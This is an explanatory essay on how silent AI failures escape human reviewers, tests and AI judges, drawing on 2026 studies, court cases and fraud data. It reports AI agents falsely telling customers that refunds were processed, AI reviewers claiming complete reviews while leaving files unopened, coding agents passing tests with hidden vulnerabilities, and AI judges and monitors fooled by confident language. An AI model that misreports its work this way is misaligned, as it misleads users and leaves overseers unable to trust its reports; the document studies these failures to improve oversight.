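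The tasks were short and the participants had little at stake. One admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. A professional responsible for the code might check it more carefully, but would also have much more code to check.

### The task after a visible failure

The study's most useful finding is that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully for a short time, and that a single success may be enough to end that extra care. Some people had described a similar effect in the interviews. One, who had caught an AI citing an article that did not exist, said that the failure "snapped me out of it".

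The evidence is weak. The 1 of 11 comes from six people, and if two or three of them happened to be poor at Python, that could explain much of the result. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was about 4.6%, just under the usual 5% threshold. The difference persisted after adjustment for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

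There is another reason for doubt. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round fixed 39% of them. If a visible failure wakes people up and the effect then wears off, they should fall back to about 39%, and there is no obvious reason why they should drop to 9%. Some of that gap is probably chance. The rise from 39% to 50% straight after a failure is also small enough to be chance. Taking all the silent defects that came after a visible failure together, participants fixed 40%, almost exactly the same as before one. (The two smaller groups add up to 13 of 35, which is 37%, so one of the published figures seems to be off by a task.)

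If the finding holds up, an AI that made fewer visible failures but just as many silent ones would get more of the silent ones past reviewers, because there would be fewer visible failures to keep reviewers alert. Suppose visible and silent failures occur independently, and reviewers catch 50% of silent failures straight after a visible one and 9% otherwise. If half of all tasks fail visibly, half of the silent failures will follow a visible one, and reviewers will catch about 30% of the silent failures. If only one task in fifty fails visibly, they will catch about 10%.

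If 39% replaces the 9%, the same change lowers the share they catch only from 44% to 39%. The share falls in both calculations, but the size of the drop depends almost entirely on those eleven tasks.

### When the reviewer has an AI to help

An obvious remedy is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this on 3,957 questions typical of AI supervision, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe, a model is being deceptive or an answer is factually right. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Three people answered each question without help, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of help. Each trio's majority answer counted as its verdict.

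Without help, the trios were right 62.5% of the time, and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 65.3% on its own. But they made different mistakes. A human reviewer is useful on the 12.7% of questions that the people got right and Sonnet got wrong.

In one form of help, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification, in random order and with no indication of which one Sonnet preferred. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

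The overall score doesn't show this because the losses and gains nearly cancel out. In every 1,000 questions, Sonnet was wrong on 347. People without help got 127 of those right, and people with help got about 71, a loss of 56. On the 653 questions that Sonnet got right, people with help gained about 48, leaving a net loss of 8 in 1,000. An organisation that looked only at the total would conclude that the help made no difference, when its reviewers were now missing nearly half of the errors they used to correct.

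The other form of help used Google's Gemini model, which split each question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly looked over its answers.

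Showing alternatives didn't prevent the problem. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of spotting deceptive models and 16% on a test of emotional understanding in conversations. They couldn't see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answers came with better-sounding justifications.

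Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, meaning that they can't be certain the help caused the drop rather than some other difference between the conditions. They also sorted the questions by whether the AI got them wrong when working alone. On some of the tests the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it was helping a person, so the advice that raters saw sometimes differed from the answer used to sort the questions. On one of those tests, a set of factual questions, people who saw Sonnet's candidates were 26 percentage points less accurate overall than people without help, though Shi and colleagues do not establish why. The drop on questions that the AI got wrong is still hard to dismiss, because it appeared with two models and two quite different kinds of help.

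### Where reviewers do better

Reviewers are more likely to catch large errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had twelve people with teaching experience score twelve teaching videos on ten qualities from 1 to 5, first on their own and then with an AI's scores in view. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these planted errors were sound enough to analyse. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong but not that the researchers had planted errors.

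The experts objected to 44% of the seeded errors and to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They objected to 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error on this scale means giving a 5 to something that deserved a 1, or the reverse, and the experts let 45% of these through even though they had already written down their own scores. The harm was limited because they seldom changed those scores after seeing the AI's.

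The AI also caught a mistake that all twelve experts had missed. One of the videos, on cell division, put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase, and the experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, apparently because they didn't know the right phase.

In one example from the courts, AI help made reviewers better overall. In the United States, a court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued does not respond, so nobody on the other side points out mistakes in the claim. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment entirely, such as a claim filed after the legal deadline. Court staff had about four minutes to review each case file of about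 55 pages. So busy people approve plausible wrong paperwork even when no AI is involved.

Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that checks whether a case file meets each of seven legal requirements and quotes the passage it relied on, with a link to the page. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each twelve cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some on questions that students working alone got right.

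Defects were rare in these files, so it is harder to say whether the assistant helped students find more of them. Students with the assistant spotted 17 of 18 cases where the amounts in two documents did not match, while those without it spotted 11. For problems with the debtor's address, students with the assistant spotted 12 of 19 and those without it spotted 13. Most of the overall gain came from fewer false alarms.

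People repeated some of the AI's mistakes in both this study and the one by Shi and colleagues, but the consequences differed because the court assistant was right much more often. On its own, it scored between 87% and 98% on each requirement, so there were few errors to repeat, whereas Sonnet was wrong on more than a third of its questions.

The students could also check the assistant's answers quickly. If an answer gave a date for the last payment, they could click through to the sentence that gave the date in a few seconds, whereas finding it without help meant searching the whole file. Raters who saw Sonnet's candidates had justifications to read but no document that could confirm or refute them. Most of the programmers' generic checks also lacked independent evidence. For example, a participant who asks the agent whether its code is right only gets another statement from the agent.

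The legal questions were also specific. Every student had a checklist that named each requirement, and even those without the assistant rejected more defective cases than the court had. The students also had more than twice as much time as the court's staff. It is therefore unclear how much the assistant would help in a real court. It might help more because people are rushed, or rushed people might stop opening the links.

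The expenses assistant could use a similar design. If it listed the five receipts it had counted beside the total, the worker would have a good chance of noticing the missing dinner, because she remembers the trip. This would work less well for the woman with the thirty-page lease. A summary could link every statement to the correct page, and she could check every link and find nothing wrong, because no link leads to the clause the summary left out.

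## Why tests and AI reviewers miss it too, and what helps

Software only partly solves the problem of tired and trusting reviewers. An automated test works as well on the thousandth expenses form as on the first, and an AI reviewer can read a thirty-page lease in seconds. Tests catch many failures, but only the mistakes their writers thought to check for, and an AI reviewer often has little evidence beyond the account that already convinced the worker.

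### Tests detect what someone thought of

Suppose the developer of the expenses assistant writes a test that gives it a list of receipts and checks that the reply contains an amount in dollars and cents. The assistant passes with $635.50. A better test compares the reply with the correct total for some sample lists. That would catch an assistant that always skips the fourth item, but not one that skips only blurred receipts, unless the samples included a blurred receipt.

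Security flaws go unnoticed in the same way, because insecure code usually still works. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding-agent systems 150 security-related tasks, such as repairing a known vulnerability, and got 1,030 usable runs. They ran the resulting code through functional checks, then through a security scanner and a scoring rule that looks for dangerous patterns. The security checks flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed the functional checks, and a manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures.

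In one task, the code built a command from outside input and ran it, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The code passed its tests because they used only harmless inputs. In 82 of the 170 cases, as in this one, the agent left out a necessary protection, and in 52 it introduced a new weakness while making the repair. In the other 36 it added a defence that an attacker could get around. Those 36 had the highest average risk score, and they may also be the hardest for a reviewer to reject, since the code visibly contains a fix.

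Some of the systems used one AI to review another's work. Among the 170 confirmed failures, these reviewers rarely flagged the security problem. That doesn't show how often they succeed, because the 170 exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and the agent then repaired.

The 170 failures were about one run in six, but that rate is a poor guide to current coding agents. Every system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and Bai and colleagues chose the tasks for their security content. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced a silent failure with the same type of weakness. Agreement among agents that share a model is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe, and this probably applies beyond the study.

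Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, found a similar problem when they tested CMBAgent, an agent system for research, on eighteen astrophysics tasks. On single-pass tasks where it had the relevant background, it did well overall, and its main failure was valid code that produced plausible but inaccurate results. In longer research tasks, it often produced physically inconsistent estimates without detecting the problem. A test that only checked whether the code ran would have missed these errors.

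### Twenty-two incidents in one running system

Experiments on single tasks can't show how long such failures last in practice. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu describes 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in spring 2026, in an assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 configuration checks, which kept passing during most of the incidents. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In roughly 70% of cases, a person discovered the failure by looking at the output as a user would and thinking, for example, that a digest looked shallow.

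The invented "platform crisis" at Hugging Face was one of these incidents. Every night, the assistant went through about 290 notes in batches, asked a language model to pick out what was interesting in each batch, and then asked a model to combine the findings. One night, a malformed character in text copied from the web cut off a request halfway, and the receiving program rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

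The job was supposed to record that message as an error. But its logging code wrote errors to the same channel as the findings, so the job saved the error messages as findings. The model that combined the findings received error codes and an instruction to find themes, and it turned the codes into a story about a platform in trouble.

Each component had done what its designer intended, so testing them one at a time would have revealed very little. The most important repair was a small change to the logging code. Wu made it send errors to a separate channel, so they could no longer get mixed up with the findings.

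The 60-day failure was in a backup to an external drive. The operating system blocked the backup job from accessing the drive, and it also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which were recorded as normal in the diagnosis.

Wu counted only failures that had gone on for a while with every automated indicator normal, so by definition tests found almost none of them. The 70% is more informative because it compares ways of finding what the tests had missed. It seems to conflict with Wu's other paper, in which someone reading the output could not have noticed 16 of 24 incidents. This may be partly because the 70% includes cases where people noticed that an expected report had not arrived.

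These figures describe one system with one user, and Wu suggests that this user may be unusually attentive. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the paper, and nobody independent checked the classification. The list includes only failures that were discovered, so the longest time on it, 60 days, is not an upper limit.

### AI judges and confident claims

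An AI judge is a language model that reads a record of an agent's work and decides whether the agent succeeded. A judge can read every record, which no human team could do for a busy customer-service agent. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well judges recognise false success.

The main data came from tau2-bench, a public set of customer-service simulations in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change bookings, orders or accounts. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct one, so what the agent wrote doesn't affect the verdict. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. A claim such as "your refund has been processed" counted as false success, while an admission that the agent could not do the task, or a transfer to a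 human, counted as honest failure. Some messages fitted neither group, and some fitted both.

| Type of task | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, about one customer in ten was told that something was done when it was not. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result for itself, and false success almost never occurred. Advani treats the link between verification and fewer false successes as a hypothesis rather than a finding, because telecom was the only type of task that allowed such checks, it had 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways.

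Advani gave about 300 of the runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani measured their performance by AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score under any prompt was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5, and many scores were close to 0.5. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not improve its result.

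A much simpler program did better. It counts words and word pairs, and learns from labelled examples which of them tend to appear in false successes. It scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training examples. If staff read the 10% of runs it ranks as most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, and about half of the runs they read would be false alarms.

Advani reports that the best judge would find only 13% of false successes when flagging the same share of runs, 10%. This comparison looks unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that nearly half the runs in its sample were false successes. Even a perfect judge could fit only about 21% of them into the top 10%. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.83 is better evidence.

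The word-counting program also had labelled examples to learn from, while the judges had none. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell below 0.7. Advani had also used wording to define false success, so the program may have merely rediscovered the definition. To check this, Advani used a second collection, AppWorld, where agents record success or failure in a database field. On AppWorld, a program that used only the sequence of actions scored 0.95, and no judge scored above 0.54.

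Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of completion. The three judges examined for this rated runs that ended with a claim of completion as more successful than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Advani deleted the closing message, Sonnet's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. Anthropic found a much larger effect of this kind in its September 2026 assessment of incidents involving its own models. An AI monitor flagged about 1% of one model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

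Judges also misread evidence that contains no boasting. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) categorized the cases in which judges accepted failed work by agents that operate phones. In some, the final screen merely resembled the right one. In others, the agent had done only part of the task or had ignored a condition such as "cheapest" or a particular date.

Judges can also be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 runs by agents that operate websites, 32% of which had succeeded. The judges saw the agent's steps and the contents of the final page. The general-purpose language models among them accepted only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, and between 11% and 23% of the runs they accepted were still failures. All the judges had difficulty detecting unwanted changes that agents made along the way.

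### Newer models as reviewers

Several of Advani's judge models were old by late 2026. Today's strongest models would probably do better, but there doesn't seem to be a published repeat of the test with them. The closest evidence is about how recent models behave when asked to review a set of documents.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave such jobs to twelve models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. One job was to vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and another was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were small enough that each model could hold them all at once. Smyth and colleagues used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that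 file.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 77%, but anyone reading their reports would know there was more to check.

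A clean report from an AI reviewer can therefore itself be a false success. Reviewers seem to miss defects mostly because they don't read everything they need to. When an agent had seen all the information needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as the others to hide an incomplete review.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five kinds of job, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

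### Checking the result against an independent record

Smyth and colleagues could tell which reviews were incomplete because they had a record that did not depend on the agent's report. Likewise, the database comparison in tau2-bench identified all 1,730 failures without interpreting anything the agents wrote. Checking an agent's work against an independent record is the most direct way to make failures more likely to be noticed. For the expenses form, that would mean comparing the total with the charges on the worker's company card.

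Checking an agent's result is hard because somebody must know what the right result looks like. tau2-bench specifies the correct final state for every task, but a real airline does not know in advance what a caller's booking ought to be. The airline can still check whether the agent did what it claimed. In one of Advani's examples, an agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund of $686, but the database contains no such refund. Looking up each claimed refund would catch this without AI or judgement, but it would miss a refund to the wrong customer or a request that the agent never mentioned.

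Much office work has no record to check it against. A company can check the sales figures in a market analysis against its accounts, but it has no such record for checking the prediction that a competitor is about to cut prices.

### Checks aimed at a named risk

A correct final result can also hide a skipped precaution. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk with a written refund procedure that includes checking that the customer is eligible. An agent that skips this check may still refund the right amount and send the same reply. Mohammadi tested judges on 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each a copy of a correct run with one planted error. In 200 of the faulty runs, the error did not change the reply.

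A judge model given only the customer's request and the agent's reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200 faulty runs, depending on the type of error. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical in both. When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and instructed it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

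The model was fairly small and ran on a single workstation, so expense need not be the obstacle. But the test was easy in some ways, because each run had about six steps and Mohammadi had planted the errors. Advani also told judges to go through each run turn by turn, but this made little difference, perhaps because those runs came from real agents handling much messier conversations. Even in Mohammadi's simpler test, the judge was poor at noticing promises Mohammadi had added to the reply. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases.

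Such checks can raise false alarms. The judge raised none in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If it were that high and 5% of real runs contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's alarms would be false, and people who see many false alarms tend to stop reading the alarms.

Some risks are specific enough to catch without an AI judge. In 42 of the 170 security failures that Bai and colleagues confirmed, the agent had kept a dangerous function already in the code. Many such functions have well-known safe replacements, and a simple rule could reject any code that still uses the dangerous version.

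Wu looked back at the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would have fully prevented none of them and given a partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of a recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases. Most of the original misses involved something nobody had thought to check. A check for a named risk therefore helps mainly after the failure has already happened once.

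Checks can fail silently too. Wu discovered that 67 of the system's checks had passed every time for months because they ran no code. Wu found this by planting a violation on purpose and seeing that the new check meant to catch it did not flag it. This is the same method as a seeded error for human reviewers, and it takes little effort because the person who wrote the check already knows what to break. More checks also mean more software to maintain. One of Wu's safeguards automatically corrected differences between the list of scheduled jobs and the jobs actually installed, and it caused three incidents.

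### Permission to answer "cannot be determined"

Detecting a problem does not help if the agent reports the result anyway. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi studied this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), using APIs, which let one program request data from another. When they sent plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research databases, 11 returned at least one normal-looking response that did not answer the request. Some ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name and counted everything, which in one case gave a number 691 times too large.

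They then built a test catalogue of 400 records with faults of this kind and asked agents how many records met certain conditions. The response contains no sign of the error, but a few more requests can expose it. Suppose a catalogue holds 120 liver samples and the agent asks how many of them come from women. If the catalogue ignores the condition about sex, it returns 120. A second request, for the number of liver samples that do not come from women, also returns 120. The two counts should add up to 120 but add up to 240, so something is wrong.

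Dip and colleagues compared ways of using this check. In one, the software around the agent added a warning to the suspicious result. In another, the software added the warning and the instructions let the agent answer that the count could not be determined. In the strictest, the software withheld the suspicious number and accepted only counts that had passed the check. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the catalogue had a silent fault.

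| What the agent received | Seven open models, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Number withheld | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

For the open models, which anyone can download, a warning alone barely helped. The agents' stated confidence fell, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they still gave the number. Most of the improvement came from adding a short sentence of permission, although error rates for individual open models ranged from 0% to 59%. Permission without a warning had no effect, so the agents needed both a reason to doubt and an acceptable way to express it.

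The warning and permission also led models to give fewer answers. With a silent fault present, the open models gave a correct count 16.4% of the time without any check and 5.0% with both. With permission, the GPT-5.6 models also became too cautious on tasks without a fault. Their accuracy on those tasks fell from 92.1% to 78.7%, while the open models lost only about one percentage point.

Withholding the number avoided that loss, but the downside depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of the tasks have a fault, an unprotected open model answers about 90 tasks in 100 and gets about 22 of those answers wrong. With the number withheld, it answers about 67 and gets about 2 wrong. Correct answers fall only from about 68 to about 65, because most of the lost answers were wrong. A user who needs a number must then find it some other way, as with any failure the user can see.

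The 1.7% applies only to faults that the check can detect, and Dip and colleagues designed both the check and the main test. When they wrote six new kinds of fault and ran them through the protective software without a model, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. Another version automatically repaired suspicious counts instead of withholding them. In 216 tasks with the new faults, it returned 79 correct counts, compared with 41 for withholding, but it also returned 102 wrong ones and marked 49 of those as verified.

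## What an unnoticed failure costs

Checks take effort to build and run, and how much effort they deserve depends on how much harm a failure does when it gets through. The office worker loses $41.75 if nobody catches the wrong total of $635.50, but only a minute if she spots the missing dinner before she submits the form. An unnoticed failure can also cause other harm that a refusal doesn't.

### How going unnoticed adds to the cost

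Other people may build on the error. If the worker's employer uses this year's claims to set next year's travel budget, the budget will also be a dinner short, and correcting the form later won't fix the budget. This can also happen in research, where people often take references from each other's papers. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated at least 146,932 AI-invented citations in 2025 alone. Journals and the moderators of preprint sites, where researchers post papers before formal review, caught only a fraction of them. How many later papers repeated the invented citations is unknown. Nonexistent references are among the easiest errors to check, so harder ones have probably got through at least as often.

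An unnoticed failure also becomes harder to correct over time. Before the worker submits the form, she can change one number. After the company has paid, she needs a corrected claim and a second approval. Once the company has closed its accounts for the year, it may refuse to reopen the claim.

The person harmed by an unnoticed failure often never saw the AI. If the assistant had counted the hotel twice, the company would have lost $318, and the manager who approved the form might not have known that an AI had added it up. Yin found that invented citations disproportionately credit men and already prominent scholars, so researchers whose real work deserved the citation may lose credit without knowing it.

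Developers also lose information. A worker who gets a refusal may complain, and the developer can then look for the cause, but a worker who accepts the wrong total of $635.50 sees no reason to complain and might even give the answer a thumbs-up. The next worker with a blurred receipt therefore gets the same mistake. Each wrong total a worker accepts also adds to her trust in the assistant.

If the failure affects a single form that nobody uses again, the only loss may be the $41.75. Two kinds of documented case show how much worse the consequences can be.

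### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its automated system for penalising jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The report appeared on 4 July 2025, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte had cited academic work that doesn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

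The department had put the report on its website, so presumably nobody there had noticed anything wrong. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed when he read a passage that credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying he knew "instantaneously" that the book was either an AI invention or a very well-kept secret. The failure was self-evident to Rudge, but few readers of a 237-page report on a welfare computer system know what Crawford has published.

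The *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in late August, about seven weeks after publication. In a new version of the report, published on 3 October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, counted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes that had been deleted in the new version. Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract.

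The refund is a poor measure of the damage. Deloitte wrote that the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, and the department also said that the substance stood. If so, the department got most of what it had paid for, and the errors took up some staff time and caused embarrassment. Rudge disagrees, arguing in PQ Magazine's *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* that nobody can trust recommendations built on a flawed method that Deloitte did not originally disclose. The footnotes were the part outsiders could check. If the analysis also contained mistakes, correcting the footnotes did not fix them, and they would affect jobseekers who had never heard of the report.

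A correction can make the remaining errors harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware legal fee dispute in which the defendants complained in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. They removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. Someone who saw only the corrected brief would have thought the lawyers had checked it.

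### Invented cases in judges' orders

Language models sometimes invent the court decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law and data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

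The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and does not consider invented citations a major problem. The database covers only invented citations that a court noticed.

When a court catches an invented case in a lawyer's brief, the lawyer may have to pay a fine and everyone loses some time. The harm is greater when the invented case gets into the judge's order. This has happened at least twice in Georgia, and both times a lawyer for the winning side seems to have written most of the order.

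According to the Court of Appeals of Georgia's decision in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Nimat Shahid's husband filed for divorce in April 2022. He notified her only by publishing a notice, and the court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case, saying he had not made a proper effort to find her. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

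Shahid pointed this out in her appeal. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. On 30 June 2025 the appeals court cancelled the order, told the lower court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the rules allow. The court said it could only speculate that AI had written the brief. Shahid had spent twenty months getting back to the point where a judge would consider her request. She might have lost and appealed even if every citation had been real, so the invented cases can't account for all of that time.

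In the second case, Hannah Payne is serving a life sentence for shooting a driver, Kenneth Herring, whom she had chased after a hit-and-run. In September 2025 a judge signed an order, largely written by the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, that denied Payne a new trial. At a hearing in March 2026, Georgia's chief justice, Nels Peterson, told Leslie that at least five of the cases cited did not exist, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. At least five more citations did not support the points they were cited for. Leslie admitted using AI and found another 12 errors herself, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*.

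The Supreme Court of Georgia sent the case back to the lower court in *Payne v. State* (2026), decided on 5 May. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reported that the justices also barred Leslie from practising before them for six months. Payne may well lose again, but for more than seven months the official answer to her request rested partly on decisions that no court had made.

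Federal judges have made the same kind of mistake in their own rulings. In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, in an order that misquoted the law and named people with no connection to the case. The same month, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a decision in a securities case that described other courts as refusing to dismiss lawsuits they had dismissed. The defendants' lawyers found the errors in both, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Both judges later said that their staff had used AI and that the decisions were issued without the usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

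Courts probably find such errors faster than most workplaces do, because each side's lawyers have a strong incentive to look for faults in the other side's work and in any ruling against them. Nobody has the same incentive to look for mistakes in a market analysis. Courts lose this protection when a defendant never responds, as in the Los Angeles debt cases that Worledge and colleagues audited.

### Frauds that last longer

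A failure may do more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. I don't know of any study that has measured this for AI errors, but fraud investigators have long compared the duration of frauds with the money lost. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for.

| Time until discovery | Share of cases | Median loss |
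|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7 to 12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13 to 18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19 to 24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25 to 36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37 to 48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49 to 60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

The loss grows roughly in proportion to how long the fraud lasts. If the typical fraud in each row ended halfway through its period, the loss per month is between $8,000 and $15,000 in every row up to five years. ACFE's overall figure is $9,400 a month, which it describes as the extra loss from each month that a fraud goes undetected.

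That description assumes that the delay causes the loss, but long delays and large losses may occur together for other reasons. Large frauds may last longer because the people who commit them are better at hiding them. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8 months and cost $50,000. Executives also took more each month, $20,700 against $6,300. If a company had caught a typical executive at 8 months, it would still have lost about $166,000, assuming a steady rate of theft, which is more than three times the loss from a typical employee. Part of the difference in losses between short and long frauds therefore comes from who commits them.

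Early discovery would still have saved the company about $309,000, assuming the executive took the money at a steady rate. If the executive had taken most of it in the first month, early discovery would have saved little.

Small frauds can also last a long time. False expense claims cost only $1,900 a month, the second-lowest rate of any type of fraud, but they went on for a median of 18 months. They may escape notice because the amounts are small, and a missing dinner may go unnoticed for the same reason.

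Most AI errors, unlike ongoing theft, don't cost more the longer they go unnoticed. A single wrong total costs $41.75 once, even if it stands for a year. The loss grows with time when a fault repeats. If the assistant drops a receipt for 100 workers every month, each month of delay costs them another $4,175 in total. Other faults cost nothing until something else goes wrong. Wu's backup failed unnoticed for 60 days, but that would have mattered only if someone had needed the backup.

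### Software defects fixed late

Software engineering textbooks taught for decades that a defect costs far more to fix the later it is found. The best-known evidence is a chart from a 1981 book by the engineer Barry Boehm, in which the cost on large projects rises about a hundredfold before the software reaches its users. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, found that nearly every later mention of the rule traced back to that book or to related work.

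They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, in which programmers had logged their working time by the minute. A coding mistake took a median of 10 minutes to fix if a programmer caught it when reviewing the code, 13 minutes in system testing and 16 minutes in the final tests with users. A mistake in the requirements, the description of what the software should do, took 13 minutes at the first review and 24 minutes in system testing. The only statistically clear difference was that planning mistakes caught when programmers first tested the code took three times as long to fix as those caught at the first review.

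In a review with the same title as the study, Wilson (2021), who had taught the old rule for more than twenty years, concluded that it was wrong. All four undergraduate textbooks Wilson still owned taught the rule.

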